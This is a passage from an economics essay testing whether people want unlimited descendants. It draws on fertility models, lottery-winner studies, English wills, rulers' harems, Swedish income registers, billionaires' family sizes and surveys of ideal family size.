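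Old-age support offers a reason other than satiation for the fall in births, but it also weakens the evidence that people wanted large families in the first place. Parents who had five children partly for farm labour and partly for support in old age did not thereby show that they wanted five descendants. The motive also seems too weak to explain most of the decline. Robert Fenge and Beatrice Scheubel studied imperial Germany, an early adopter of state pensions, and estimated that pensions explain at most 15% of the fall in its birth rate between 1895 and 1907. Becker doubted that children had been profitable on balance even earlier. He pointed out that American couples in 1850 had fewer children than they physically could, which makes little sense if another child would have brought both pleasure and money.

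### Parents who care about the whole line

The argument from birth rates concerns descendants, but the parents in the models so far care only about their own children. Becker and Robert Barro (1988), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, extended the theory to later generations by assuming that parents value their children's welfare, which in turn depends on the grandchildren's welfare, and so on. Barro and Becker (1989), in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, placed such parents in an economy whose wages and interest rates depend on how many children they have. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, call the result the workhorse model for studying the economics of modern fertility.

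A common way of writing a parent's total welfare is

*U* = *u*(*c*) + α*n*^(1 − ε) *U*′,

where *U*′ is the welfare of each child and α (alpha) is the weight the parent would give an only child. With *n* children, each gets a weight of α/*n*^ε. The parameter ε (epsilon) therefore sets how fast the weight per child falls as the family grows, and it determines what kind of wish the parent has.

If ε is 0, each child counts fully, so the value parents place on equally well-off children rises in proportion to their number. If ε is 0.5, four children count twice as much as one and a hundred count ten times as much, so each additional child adds less, but the total has no ceiling. If ε is 1, the number of children doesn't matter, only their average welfare. The original model puts ε between 0 and 1 and treats welfare as positive, which makes parents scale-seeking by assumption.

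The same formula applies to every later generation. With ε and α both at 0.5, a million descendants ten generations on would together count for about as much as the parent's own life, if everyone lived equally well. The parent may still have only two children, because raising each one takes up the parent's own time and reduces what the parent can consume now.

The original model, however, wrongly predicts that births should have risen with industrial growth. Jones and Schoonbroodt (2007), in *Complements versus Substitutes and Trends in Fertility Choice in Dynastic Models*, traced this to the assumption that people readily accept less consumption in one period for more in another. Under this assumption, faster wage growth makes having children more attractive because future children will be better off.

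Jones and Schoonbroodt therefore tried the opposite assumption, that people strongly dislike uneven consumption. Welfare in their model must then be negative, and having more children brings it closer to zero. If the children will be richer, welfare is already closer to zero and each extra child improves it less, so growth lowers births. Their simulation of the United States since 1800 produced a fall from 36.3 to 17.2 births a year per thousand people, about two-thirds of the real decline. Faster growth caused most of the predicted fall before 1880, and lower mortality caused most of it afterwards.

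This makes the Barro-Becker model hard to use against premise 3, because the version that fits American history better is also the one with satiable parents. The shortfall can only shrink to zero, so there is a limit to how much parents can gain from having more children. In the simplest version with the value they favoured, the shortfall is inversely proportional to the square of the number of children. Two children leave a quarter of the shortfall that one child leaves, and four leave a sixteenth.

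The fit is poor evidence about the ceiling, though, because a single parameter controls both how people feel about uneven consumption and whether their wish for descendants has a limit. *The Elasticity of Intergenerational Substitution, Parental Altruism, and Fertility Choice* (Córdoba and Ripoll, 2018) partly separates these effects by distinguishing how willingly people shift consumption between years of their own lives from how willingly they trade their own consumption for their children's. Its calibration puts the second elasticity at about 2.5. In the standard Barro-Becker model, which uses one parameter for both elasticities, values above 1 imply no ceiling.

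Parents' concern for their children's welfare also weakens the argument that richer people have fewer children because their time is worth more. A highly paid parent gives up more to have a child, but if the child will be highly paid too, the child's life is also worth more to the parent. Jones and colleagues showed that when pay differences between families are permanent and raising children takes only time, the two effects cancel and every family has the same number of children. Córdoba and Ripoll (2014), in *Intergenerational transfers and the fertility-income relationship*, proposed that one reason the effects don't cancel in practice is that parents can't legally recover the cost of an upbringing from the child's later earnings. If they could, family size would not depend on the parents' income. Instead, parents must reduce their own consumption, and richer parents give up more.

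### Husbands' pay and other imperfect tests

Until recently, most husbands did little childcare, so a husband's earnings were the nearest thing many couples had to unearned wealth. His pay adds to what the couple can spend without raising the wages she gives up to care for a child. In the logarithmic model, if those lost wages are the only cost of children, the number of children, *n*, is proportional to 1 plus the ratio of his wage to hers. If they earn the same and his pay then doubles while hers stays the same, they should have 50% more children in this model.

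Real couples respond far less than that, if they respond at all. Jones and colleagues compared three studies of American families, each of which held the wife's earning power constant. In the first, Blau and van der Klaauw found that a substantial rise of one standard deviation in men's wages meant 0.17 more children per Black woman, some increase for Hispanic women and no clear effect for white women. In the second, the effect was positive for younger wives and negative for older ones. The third used schooling as a measure of earning power and found that husbands with more schooling had fewer children. Research on couples in which the husband lost his job found no significant change in how many children they eventually had. On its face, this evidence counts against a strong wish for more children, and it is the most direct evidence on premise 1 in the economic literature covered so far.

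But a husband's pay is a poor guide to how a windfall would affect family size, because people choose both their careers and their partners. People who would rather travel and eat in good restaurants than raise a large family have more reason to train for well-paid work, and they may marry people like themselves. High pay and small families would then go together even if extra money made everyone have more children. Jones and colleagues found this explanation more robust than the one based on the price of time, since it doesn't depend on how readily people substitute consumption for children. However, it explains only why richer couples have fewer children than their neighbours, not why nearly everyone has fewer than their great-grandparents did, unless tastes also changed.

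Social norms could also weaken the effect of money on family size. Alexandrie and Eden consider both the Barro-Becker model and one in which social factors determine the ideal family size that parents aim for. Parents who keep to a norm of two might not use a windfall to have more children, even though they would happily have had four in a society where four was usual.

Jones and colleagues name gifts, bequests and lottery winnings among the few kinds of income that are truly separate from work. Bequests tend to come from rich parents, who also pass on their schooling and tastes, but lottery winners are picked from among the players by chance, and the prize doesn't change their hourly pay.

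## What people do with a windfall

Lotteries come close to the experiment needed to test premise 1, because chance decides how much each winner gets and a prize doesn't change the winner's hourly pay. If most people want descendants without limit, and such people use extra resources to have more children, big winners should go on to have clearly larger families than small winners.

Lottery winners have only slightly larger families than other people. Economists have followed winners in Sweden, Taiwan and the United States, and a weighted average of the three results is about one extra child within five years for every $10 million in prizes.

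### Small effects in very different lotteries

The Swedish study, *Fortunate Families?* (2026), makes the tightest comparisons. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 77,000 lottery players who were aged 18 to 44 when they played. Some subscribed to a monthly draw, some had savings accounts that entered them in one, and some won a scratch-card prize whose size they then drew live on television. The researchers compared only players with the same chances, such as subscribers who held the same number of tickets in the same month. Most players won little or nothing and serve as the comparison group, while 545 won more than a million kronor.

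A million kronor was about $140,000, or between five and six years of a typical Swede's disposable income. Ten years later, winners had 0.033 more children per million kronor, or one extra child for every thirty people who won that much. People who won small prizes had 0.39 children over the same ten years, so the increase was about 8%. Per million kronor, the increase was 0.056 children for men and 0.008 for women, and the figure for women is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between men and women could be due to chance. The overall estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.066.

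Shopping receipts in Taiwan also serve as lottery tickets. Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility*, used tax records to follow about 407,000 people aged 20 to 44 who won on receipts or ordinary tickets. The records don't show how many tickets people bought, and heavy players might differ from others, so Tsai and colleagues compared winners with people who won similar sums six years later, using data from the years before the later group won.

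In the simplest comparison, people who won more than NT$1 million (NT$4.7 million on average) had 0.317 more children six years after the win than just before it. Future winners had 0.254 more over a matching period, a difference of 0.063 children. The full statistical model, which also uses the size of each prize, gives the same figure for a prize of NT$5 million (about $165,000). That is one extra child for every sixteen such winners, and a fifth more births than they would otherwise have had.

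Most of the increase in Taiwan came from first births. An NT$5 million prize led to an average of 0.10 more children for people who had none, but only 0.03 more for people who were already parents. The parents spent more on the children they had. They became nearly 6 percentage points more likely to own a home in a neighbourhood that sends many students to top universities, and the share of their children who had studied abroad by age 19 roughly doubled from 1.4%. This is the trade-off that Becker and Lewis described, and it complicates the test because a winner who decides that every child should study abroad makes the next child more expensive.

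American lottery winners had children sooner, but hardly any more of them. In *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025) applied a similar design to 888,000 people who won state lotteries between the ages of 25 and 44. For each $100,000 won, the chance of having a baby in the following year rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 4.8%. Among people without children, it rose by 0.9 points. But after five years, winners had only 0.0007 more children per $100,000 won, and the data rule out an effect larger than 0.01.

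The 815 Americans who won more than $1 million, with an average prize of $6.8 million, are a possible exception. They had 0.07 more children on average, a result on the edge of statistical significance. A disproportionate share of the winners who had a baby sooner neither worked nor studied in the years after the birth. The money seems to have paid mainly for time at home, which fits the theory that a parent's own time is a large part of the cost of a child.

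The longest follow-up is of an 1832 lottery in which Georgia gave away land it was taking from the Cherokee. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie traced about 14,000 white men who were eligible to enter. According to Cesarini and colleagues, winners received land worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay, and over the next eighteen years they had 0.18 more children than losers. That effect is more than five times the Swedish one, though the prizes were worth about the same number of years of income. But children worked on farms in 1832, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that winners may have put their gains into farmland, which would have made a child's labour more valuable. If so, the prize reduced the net cost of a child as well as making the father richer.

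### Why the countries differ

A cash prize made the least difference in the United States, even though American parents get less public help than Swedish or Taiwanese ones. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the cost of children and the difficulty of borrowing probably don't explain the differences between the three countries, although within Taiwan the effect was much larger for winners who had no savings.

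Lottery studies suggest that marriage explains some of the extra births among winners. In Taiwan, winners' higher marriage rate accounts for about 29% of the extra births. Cesarini and colleagues attribute 20% to 40% of the extra births among Swedish men to more marriages and fewer divorces. American winners also married more, but did not have more children in total.

If marriage is part of the explanation, making everyone richer might have a smaller effect than making a few people richer. A prize may help a man marry because it makes him better off than his rivals, an advantage he would not gain if they all received the same prize. Cesarini and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as a likely upper bound on the effect of a general rise in wealth.

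*Household structure decisions and positive wealth shocks* (Pérez and Muñiz, 2025) studied households in Spanish provinces enriched by Christmas lottery prizes. Bulman and colleagues report that both marriages and births rose in those provinces. This is some evidence that winners didn't merely beat their neighbours to the available partners, since the provincial totals need not have changed if they had. But a province full of winners may also have more jobs and higher house prices, and the Spanish data don't show how many people won or how much, so nobody can calculate the number of children per euro from this result.

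### Ten million dollars per extra child

Cesarini and colleagues put the three modern studies on a common scale and averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Dividing $100,000 by each result gives the prize money per extra child.

| | Extra children per $100,000, after five years | Prize money per extra child |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.021 | $4.7 million |
| Taiwan | 0.014 | $7.4 million |
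| United States | 0.0007 (could easily be zero) | $143 million |
| Weighted average | 0.0095 | $10.5 million |

The confidence interval for the average is about $6.6 million to $26 million per child. The three countries differ by somewhat more than chance would usually produce, so the average may not describe any of them well. The average also relies on a 2022 draft of the Taiwanese paper. In the current version, the five-year effect is 0.020 children per $100,000, adjusted for Taiwan's lower prices, which would lower the average to roughly $9 million per child. Sweden's ten-year result implies about $4.2 million per child.

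All these figures are far above the cost of a child. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income married couple would spend about $234,000 raising a child born in 2015 to age 17, excluding university and the parents' lost earnings. The pooled figure is 45 times that.

If 105 people win $100,000 each, between them they have one more child than they would have had. If that child costs $234,000, they spend only about 2% of their combined $10.5 million on enlarging their families. Doubling the cost to allow for the parents' time brings the share to between 4% and 5%. They may also spend more on the children they already have, as the Taiwanese parents did, but that doesn't give them more descendants.

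### What a wish without a ceiling predicts

The logarithmic model assumes that a parent without a windfall has two children, and that there is no limit to how many a parent could want. In this model, the number of children rises in proportion to the parent's total resources, including any windfall.

If a Swedish winner works for forty years at the median disposable income of 178,100 kronor and has no other wealth, their lifetime earnings are about 7.1 million kronor. A prize of a million kronor adds 14%, so the model predicts 14% more children, or 0.28 on top of the original two. The actual increase of 0.033 is about an eighth of that. If the winner shares the prize with a partner who earns the same, the prediction falls to 0.14, which is still about four times the actual increase.

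The model of a satiable parent predicts 0.11 extra children, which is also much too high, so this is not strong evidence for satiable preferences. Real winners have fewer extra children than either model predicts, so something other than a limit on how many children they want must be holding them back.

The most likely reason is that most of them were well into their childbearing years. The Swedish winners were 34 on average and already had 1.2 children. Suppose that, because of age, partners and settled plans, a prize could only scale up the births still to come. Winners of small prizes had 0.39 children in the next ten years, so a 14% increase would add only 0.05. The corresponding figure for the satiable parent is 0.02. The Swedish estimate lies between the two and is too imprecise to exclude either.

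Larger prizes distinguish better between the models. The table below covers winners in the United States and Taiwan. It makes the same allowance for births still to come and again assumes forty years of work, at the average income of each country's winners before the prize. The American prize is $2.4 million, the median of those above $1 million. The Taiwanese prize is NT$50 million (about $1.65 million), the smallest in the top group.

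| Prize | Size in lifetimes of income | Predicted, no ceiling | Predicted, satiable | Actual extra children (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1 million kronor, after 10 years | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| United States, over $1 million, after 5 years | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
| Taiwan, over NT$50 million, after 6 years | 4 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 (0.07 to 0.48) |

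The biggest winners behaved much more like the satiable parent. Taiwanese jackpot winners could easily have paid for several more children, but on average they had about a quarter of a child more. This is the evidence on premise 1 most favourable to the argument from birth rates. It is more informative than any country's history because the winners' wealth rose without a rise in their wages.

The comparison is rough and rests on few people. Having 1.3 extra children in six years would be hard for someone who is 32 and possibly single, however much they wanted them. Tsai and colleagues mention biological limits as one reason why each additional dollar has less effect when prizes are very large. They also suggest that each additional child may be worth less to the parents. These explanations have opposite implications for premise 3, and the birth records aren't enough to distinguish them. A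 winner who sets a much higher standard for each child would also stop early, even if there were no limit to how many children they wanted.

### Job losses, house prices and energy booms

Economists have also studied people whose finances changed for reasons outside their control, and many of these studies find larger effects than those of American lottery wins. Tsai and colleagues cite work by Michael Lovenheim and Kevin Mumford finding that a $100,000 rise in home value increased American homeowners' chance of having a baby by 16 to 18%. A lottery prize of that size increased it by about 9% in the first year and not at all later.

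Rising house prices make owners richer, but they also make an extra bedroom more expensive, which should discourage births. In China, Hong Liu, Lili Liu and Fei Wang found that births fell when homes gained value. The higher price of space can't explain why the American homeowners responded more strongly than the lottery winners, since it should have weakened their response. Timing might explain the difference. Bulman and colleagues point out that the studies of house prices and local job markets mostly count births soon after the change, and their own lottery winners also had more babies at first.

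Losing a job reduces income, but it also frees up time and makes the future less certain. Jason Lindo found that American couples had fewer children after the husband lost his job. In Finland, Kristiina Huttunen and Jenni Kellokumpu found that births fell more when the woman lost her job than when the man did, even though the man's job loss cost the family more money. If income were all that mattered, the man's job loss should have reduced births more.

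Energy booms come closer to a windfall, because coal mining and fracking mainly raise the pay of men, who do less of the childcare. Dan Black and colleagues found that births rose during the Appalachian coal boom, and Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson found the same for the fracking boom. But a boom also attracts newcomers, pushes up rents and improves local prospects, so it changes more than families' incomes.

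Cesarini and colleagues reviewed twenty studies of these kinds, most of them about job loss. Men with higher income generally had more children, but many of the studies found that women with higher income had fewer. Income and substitution effects would produce that pattern if mothers give up most of the time needed to raise children. The studies are therefore good evidence that the earnings parents give up to spend time on children matter, but weaker evidence of how many children people would have if those forgone earnings stayed fixed.

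### What the prizes can't test

Five to ten years is a short period for judging family size. If winners merely have the same children sooner, early results exaggerate the effect, as they would have in the United States. Early results can also miss children who come later. The Swedish effect barely grew between the fifth year and the tenth, from 0.029 to 0.033. In Taiwan, the effect was still growing in the sixth year among people who had won at 30 or older. Those winners were about 43 by then, which left little time for later births to cancel the gain, so at least some of the extra children probably added to final family size.

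Age also limits winners' ability to have more children. Taiwanese winners in their twenties had 0.10 more children per NT$5 million, compared with 0.05 for older winners. In Sweden, the gap between men and women was widest among people who won after 35, when many women can no longer have children but men of the same age still can. The lack of a clear effect for Swedish women may therefore reflect biology rather than a weaker wish for children. Winners of either sex also need a partner who wants another child. A prize at 18, before someone has chosen a career, a partner and a home, might change family size much more than one at 34, but the samples contain too few large prizes won at 18 to tell.

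Even the jackpots are small compared with the wealth advanced AI might bring. A million kronor is a seventh of a Swede's lifetime earnings, and the top Taiwanese prizes start at about four lifetimes' earnings. In the model with no ceiling, someone with a thousand lifetimes' income would want about two thousand children, but they would reach the limits of their time and body long before they ran out of money. A cash prize does little to relax those limits. Technology that took over most of the work of pregnancy and childcare would relax them a great deal by reducing the time and physical effort each child takes, a change no lottery has tested.

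Lottery winners also still live in a society where one or two children is the norm. Sudden wealth for everyone could change that norm in either direction, and comparing individual winners with their neighbours would not reveal the change.

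## Family size among the rich and the super-rich

Lottery winners have usually settled on a partner, a home and a rough number of children before they win. People who are rich for most of their adult lives have decades to use their money to have more children, and some are far richer than any lottery winner. They differ from their neighbours in more than money, but they allow a test of premise 2 within countries. If getting richer generally means having fewer children, the rich should have the smallest families. They did in most industrial countries for much of the twentieth century, but English records show the opposite before about 1780, and the pattern no longer holds in Sweden.

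### English wills

*Survival of the Richest* (Clark and Hamilton, 2006) used English wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest men left about twice as many children as the poorest. The economy was barely growing, so many children of the rich ended up poorer than their parents.

*Malthus to Modernity* (Clark and Cummins, 2015) extended the work to 14,865 men who died between 1500 and 1914. Wills usually show a man's property and how many of his children were still alive. Among men who married before 1780, the richest tenth averaged 4.2 surviving children and the poorest tenth 2.4. Better survival explains only about a tenth of the gap, and the rest came from births. Outside London, the richest third of couples had about 5.8 births and the poorest third 4.2. Brides in both groups were about the same age, but richer couples had their children closer together and kept having them for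 longer. Rich men were also more likely to marry. About 12% of the richest died with no sign of ever having married, compared with about 20% of the poorest.

These men behaved as people who want descendants without limit would under premise 1, but it is less clear that they did so by choice. Historians generally think that few English couples of the time deliberately limited births within marriage. Rich women were also better fed and could hire wet nurses, and a mother who doesn't breastfeed becomes fertile again sooner, so some of the extra children may have been a side effect of wealth.

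The pattern disappeared within about forty years. Among men who married from 1780 onwards, rich and poor alike averaged about 3.2 surviving children. The richest third had 1.5 fewer births per marriage than before, while the poorest third had about half a birth more. These changes offset each other in the national figures, which is why England's decline seems to start only in the 1870s. Clark and Cummins measured wealth relative to wages, so the rich men of 1800 could support a large family about as easily as those of 1700, but they had smaller families. This is better evidence for premise 2 than most national histories provide, because it compares people of similar wealth before and after the change. It also means that something other than wealth must have changed.

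Wills omit some children, and by the 1860s only about one man in eight left a will. Hardly any of those men were poor. Older men also tend to have more property and more children, so allowing for age reduces the richest tenth's advantage in family size over the poorest before 1780 from 75% to 60%.

The advantage may not have extended to the very top of society. De La Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf found that English elites married less and were more often childless, and that the middle classes left the most descendants. Clark and Cummins themselves cite older research showing that dukes' families generally had fewer surviving children than average between 1350 and 1729. These findings can be reconciled with an advantage among the rich because a man in the richest tenth of those who left wills was much more likely to be a prosperous farmer than a duke.

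### Rulers with hundreds of children

A few rulers had far more children than any English merchant. The Guinness Book of Records credits Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, with 888. Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who visited in 1704, reported 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. *The Case of Moulay Ismael* (Oberzaucher and Grammer, 2014) uses simulations to test whether this was possible. It adds an estimate for daughters, for a total of 1,171 children in 32 years. To father that many, Moulay Ismail would have needed to have sex about 0.8 to 1.6 times a day, depending on the model of conception. In the simulations, increasing the harem beyond 65 to 110 women added no more children, and the paper suggests that one purpose of having more women may have been to keep them from other men.

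Busnot also reported that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth. If Busnot was right, Moulay Ismail had hundreds of his children killed, which is hard to reconcile with wanting as many descendants as possible. He may have wanted sons, sex or a display of power.

Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Persia from 1797 to 1834, had 260 children according to court historians, and 101 of them outlived him. *The offspring sex ratio at birth* (Saadat, 2024) recounts that one of the historians listed 157 wives by name, which gives an average of 1.7 children per listed wife. Other accounts put the number of wives at 300 to 1,000, which would make the average lower. An Austrian doctor who worked in Iran decades later described ordinary families in which two or fewer of six children survived. So the shah's wives probably had far fewer births each than other women.

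Polygyny, in which one man has several wives, gives some men enormous families without making the average family larger, because the men who would otherwise have married those women have fewer children or none. Moulay Ismail's wealth and power gave him access to many women, which a society can't give to all its men. His example shows how many children one man can have, but not what would happen if everyone had more resources.

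### Lifetime income in Sweden

The best modern evidence comes from Sweden, where tax and birth registers cover the whole population. In *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, the demographer Martin Kolk (2022) added up the yearly incomes, from age 20 onwards, of people born there between 1940 and 1970. A single year's income can be misleading, because a future surgeon may still be a student that year, or a well-paid mother may be on leave.

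Swedish men with higher lifetime incomes had more children, whichever year they were born in. The lowest income groups averaged fewer than 1.5 children by age 50, and the higher groups well over two. At the very top, where there were few men, the average was close to 3.5 for those born in 1940 and close to 2.5 for those born in 1950 and 1960, about one more than in the lowest groups.

For women, the pattern reversed within a generation. Among those born in 1940, women with higher incomes had fewer children. Among those born in 1960, the number of children rose with income until somewhat above the typical income, then dipped slightly. Subsidised day care and paid parental leave had made it easier to combine a job with a family. Part of the reversal comes from Kolk's use of disposable income, which includes parental-leave payments and the child allowance, which normally goes to the mother.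 The link for women is weak when only earnings from work are counted. Even so, women born in 1970 who had two children by age 42 had earned more than childless women of the same age, despite spending an average of more than two years away from work.

Much of the difference in family size between rich and poor comes from whether people have any children at all. Childless men and women have the lowest incomes, and fewer than 7% of Swedes have four or more children. In an invented example with a slope of the size that Kolk found, 40% of poor men are childless and the rest average 2.4 children, while 10% of rich men are childless and the rest average 2.6. The overall averages are then 1.4 and 2.3, and childlessness accounts for four-fifths of the gap. Third and fourth children are also somewhat more common among Swedes with high incomes, but families with five or more children are not.

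Kolk could not tell how much of this pattern is due to money. Poor health may lower men's earnings and also keep them single, and fathers may work more because they have children to support. Cesarini and colleagues compared lottery winners with the general pattern in Sweden and found that prizes and ordinary income are mostly associated with similar differences in marriage and births, for both men and women. This suggests that money causes at least part of the pattern. Winning a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or about 30%, and the effect was concentrated among men with below-median incomes. It had no clear effect on whether unmarried women married. Money still improves men's access to partners, though far less than when rich men kept harems.

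This makes the Swedish slope weaker evidence of a wish for more and more children than it first appears. If poor men are childless because they can't find a partner, extra income moves them from no children to the usual two, but has much less effect on men who already have two. A wish for a limited number of children would produce this pattern. A wish for ever more children could too, because most of the rich in these data earn their money by working, so they lose a lot of earnings when they spend time with children.

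Sweden may be ahead of other countries rather than an exception. In N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Kolk points to similar findings in the United States and Finland, and he expects the positive link between income and fertility to spread. But the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, notes that in rich countries the most educated women, who presumably have the best income prospects, still typically have the fewest children.

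### Hired childcare

In the United States, the most educated women may no longer fit that description. In *Do Highly Educated Women Choose Smaller Families?* (2015), the economists Moshe Hazan and Hosny Zoabi calculated fertility rates by schooling for 2001 to 2011 and found a U-shaped pattern. The rate fell from 2.24 children for women who had not finished high school to 2.09 for those who had and 1.78 for those with some college, then rose to 1.88 for women with a bachelor's degree and 1.96 for those with an advanced degree. Women with bachelor's or advanced degrees also worked longer hours. Like the TFR, these rates can mislead when women are postponing births.

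Hazan and Zoabi attribute this to highly educated women paying other people to do much of the childcare and housework. As pay became more unequal, an hour of a nanny's time cost a smaller share of a lawyer's hourly earnings. *Why Did Rich Families Increase Their Fertility?* (2018), by Michael Bar, Hazan, Zoabi and two others, makes the same argument about income. It finds that rich American families came to have more children between 1980 and 2010, which weakened the link between income and family size. In its model, a higher minimum wage reduces births among high-earning women because it makes help more expensive.

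Hired help makes it possible to distinguish parents whose wish for children has no ceiling from parents whose wish is satiable. Without it, both have two children at any wage. Suppose a carer on an ordinary wage can do half the work. Parents who earn that same wage still have two children. A parent who earns twice as much has 2.7 children if the wish has no ceiling and 2.2 if it is satiable. At four times the wage, the figures are 3.2 and 2.4.

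American women with advanced degrees earn roughly twice as much as women with some college, and in Hazan and Zoabi's figures they have 0.18 more children. That is close to the 0.2 predicted for a parent whose desire for children has a ceiling, and far from the 0.7 predicted for a parent with no ceiling. But the comparison depends on the guess that parents can hand over half the work of raising children. If they can or will hand over only a tenth, even a parent with no ceiling would have only 2.1 children at twice the wage. Women with long educations also start families later, which leaves less time for a third child.

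### Counting billionaires' children

Billionaires can hire as much help as they like, and most of their income comes from what they own, so they would hardly notice any income lost by spending an afternoon with a child. They come closest to having the resources that advanced AI might bring, but nobody has counted their children really well.

The best count covers the 400 richest Americans of 2009. *Revisiting a Sample of U.S. Billionaires* (Schnettler, 2013) started from a Forbes magazine list to study whether the rich have more sons. Forbes's information on children was patchy, so Schnettler and his assistants spent about two hours on each person, searching newspapers and the web. They found 20 childless people and 364 parents, who had 1,165 biological children of known sex, or 3.2 per parent. The average is about 3.1 if we include the childless and the few children whose sex they could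 not establish.

That is only about half a child more than other Americans of the same age had, although the fortunes on the list are thousands of times larger than the average household's. Most people on the list were born before 1950, and American women born in the early 1940s averaged roughly two and a half children.

The count is old, covers only one country, and relies on what journalists and families chose to make public, so it would miss children whom a rich man kept secret. Many of these people also made their money after most of their children were born. About 126 of the 400 had inherited their wealth, but Schnettler's paper compares only the share of sons, so it doesn't show whether the heirs had larger families.

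A wider but cruder count gives similar results. *A Trivers-Willard Effect in Contemporary Humans* (Cameron and Dalerum, 2009) used Forbes's world list for 2008, which gave the number of children for 910 of 1,046 billionaires. Only 44, or 5%, had none. One man had 61 children, another had 37, and everyone else had fewer than 20. No woman had more than seven. An undated Business Insider slideshow, *The 6 most common traits amongst the world's billionaires*, also used Forbes data but put the childless at 21%. Perhaps someone counted missing entries as zeros, since doing that to the 2008 list would raise its figure from 5% to 17%. According to the slideshow, 25% of billionaires have four children and 17% have five or more. If that is right, large families are several times as common among billionaires as among Swedes, even though billionaires average only about three children.

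A billionaire whose desire for children had no limit could afford many more than three. In the logarithmic model, such a parent devotes a fifth of all resources to children, or $200 million out of $1 billion. The number of children this pays for depends on how much the parent thinks each should have. The first row of the table adds the Department of Agriculture's estimate of $234,000 for a middle-class upbringing to $200,000 for an American surrogate, which is towards the upper end of the usual price range.

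| What each child gets | Cost per child | Children for $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| A surrogate birth and a middle-class upbringing | $434,000 | about 460 |
| Full-time nannies and private schools | $3 million | 67 |
| The same, and $10 million to inherit | $13 million | 15 |
| The same, and $100 million to inherit | $103 million | 2 |

A billionaire with three children could therefore still want descendants without limit, if a proper heir needs a fortune. This would be an extreme case of Becker and Lewis's trade-off between the number of children and the amount spent on each. It can't be the whole explanation, because some billionaires leave their children very little of what they own. Bill Gates was already the richest person in the world when his first child was born in 1996. He has three children and has said that they will inherit less than 1% of his wealth. The rest is going to charity,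 so he didn't stop at three to save his fortune for them.

### Men who have dozens

A few rich men have gone much further, using methods unavailable to earlier generations. The most extreme case in the news is Xu Bo, the founder of the Chinese games company Duoyi Network. *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children* (Burleigh, 2026, in Fortune) draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Xu was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children in the United States and had fathered or was fathering at least eight others through surrogates there. His company had reportedly put the total at more than 100. It has since accused the newspaper of fabrication, and says that only 12 were born in America. Posts on social media accounts linked to Xu were about wanting "50 high-quality sons", and he told a court in 2023 that he hoped to have about 20 American-born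 children who would one day take over his business.

In 2018, the BBC reported that a Bangkok court had given Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a wealthy Japanese businessman, sole custody of 13 children he had fathered through Thai surrogates.

Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging service Telegram, has six children with three partners. He also donated sperm to a clinic, which told him that more than 100 pregnancies had resulted. According to Burleigh, the donor-conceived children live in 12 countries, and Durov's will gives them the same rights as the other six. Elon Musk had at least 14 children with four women as of April 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. He has often warned that falling birth rates threaten civilisation, so he may want a more populous world as well as a large family.

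These men show that the means exist and that a billionaire can easily afford them, but very few billionaires use them. Forbes listed 3,028 billionaires in 2025, according to NDTV's *Forbes 2025* (2025). Even if thirty billionaires had twenty or more children each, which is several times the number of such billionaires the press has found, they would be only 1% of the list. Custom and fear of ridicule probably deter some of the others, and their partners may too, but people this rich ignore custom in many other ways.

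Sperm donation is a broader test because it doesn't require wealth. Almost any healthy young man could have ten or more biological children through clinics, without paying for their upbringing or giving up much time. Yet clinics in many countries struggle to find enough donors, which would be unlikely if men generally wanted as many genetic descendants as possible. A few men do try to father many children this way. In 2023, a Dutch court ordered a musician to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550. Most men evidently don't place much value on descendants they will never meet, which fits the view that evolution left people with a desire for sex and for children to care for. The shortage doesn't show that men would refuse a fifth child of their own if raising one were as easy as donating.

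The exceptions don't all want the same thing. Xu's reported remarks are about heirs for a company, and even fifty sons is a finite target. Durov has said that he first donated sperm to help a friend who couldn't have children. None of this proves that any of them has a scale-seeking preference, but two or three children clearly weren't enough for them. They are too few to noticeably change the average family size in a census, but they might matter a good deal if people like them came to control a large share of the resources.

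## How many children people say they want

Family size depends on money, age, partners and luck as well as on what people want, so researchers ask people directly how many children they want. In most of the world the most common answer is two, which is more than people in most rich countries now have. Very few respondents give a number large enough to suggest that they want as many children as possible.

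### Three ways of asking

Surveys may ask how many children are ideal for a family in general, how many the respondent would ideally have, or how many they intend to have. One person can give a different answer to each question. A woman of 38 might think three children are best for most families, ideally want two herself, and intend to have one because she has only just met her partner.

Intentions depend most on circumstances and change with them. The OECD's *Ideal and actual number of children* (2016) cites Australian research in which, within five years, about 40% of men and 35% of women aged 18 to 39 changed the total number of children they expected to have, slightly more often upwards than downwards. In the Netherlands, most people lowered their intentions as they got older. People's ideals for themselves are a better guide to premise 3, because respondents can imagine better circumstances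 than their own, though they aren't told how much better.

The general question may partly measure what people think is normal or responsible. Starkey (2022), in *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility*, objected to articles that use the answers as evidence that Americans have fewer children than they want. In Europe, at least, the general question doesn't seem to inflate the figures. When the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, asked both questions in 2011, people in many countries, especially women, named slightly fewer children for families in general than for themselves.

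### Two, sometimes three

Sobotka and Beaujouan's *Two Is Best?* (2014) analysed the answers of women of childbearing age in 168 surveys from 37 European countries between 1979 and 2012. About six in ten considered two children ideal, and countries where women used to name more had converged on two. Sobotka and Beaujouan found hardly any evidence of average ideals below 1.9. In the Eurobarometer, personal ideals averaged about 2.3 for women and just under 2.2 for men. Irish women had the highest average, at 2.8, while Austrians of both sexes averaged below replacement level.

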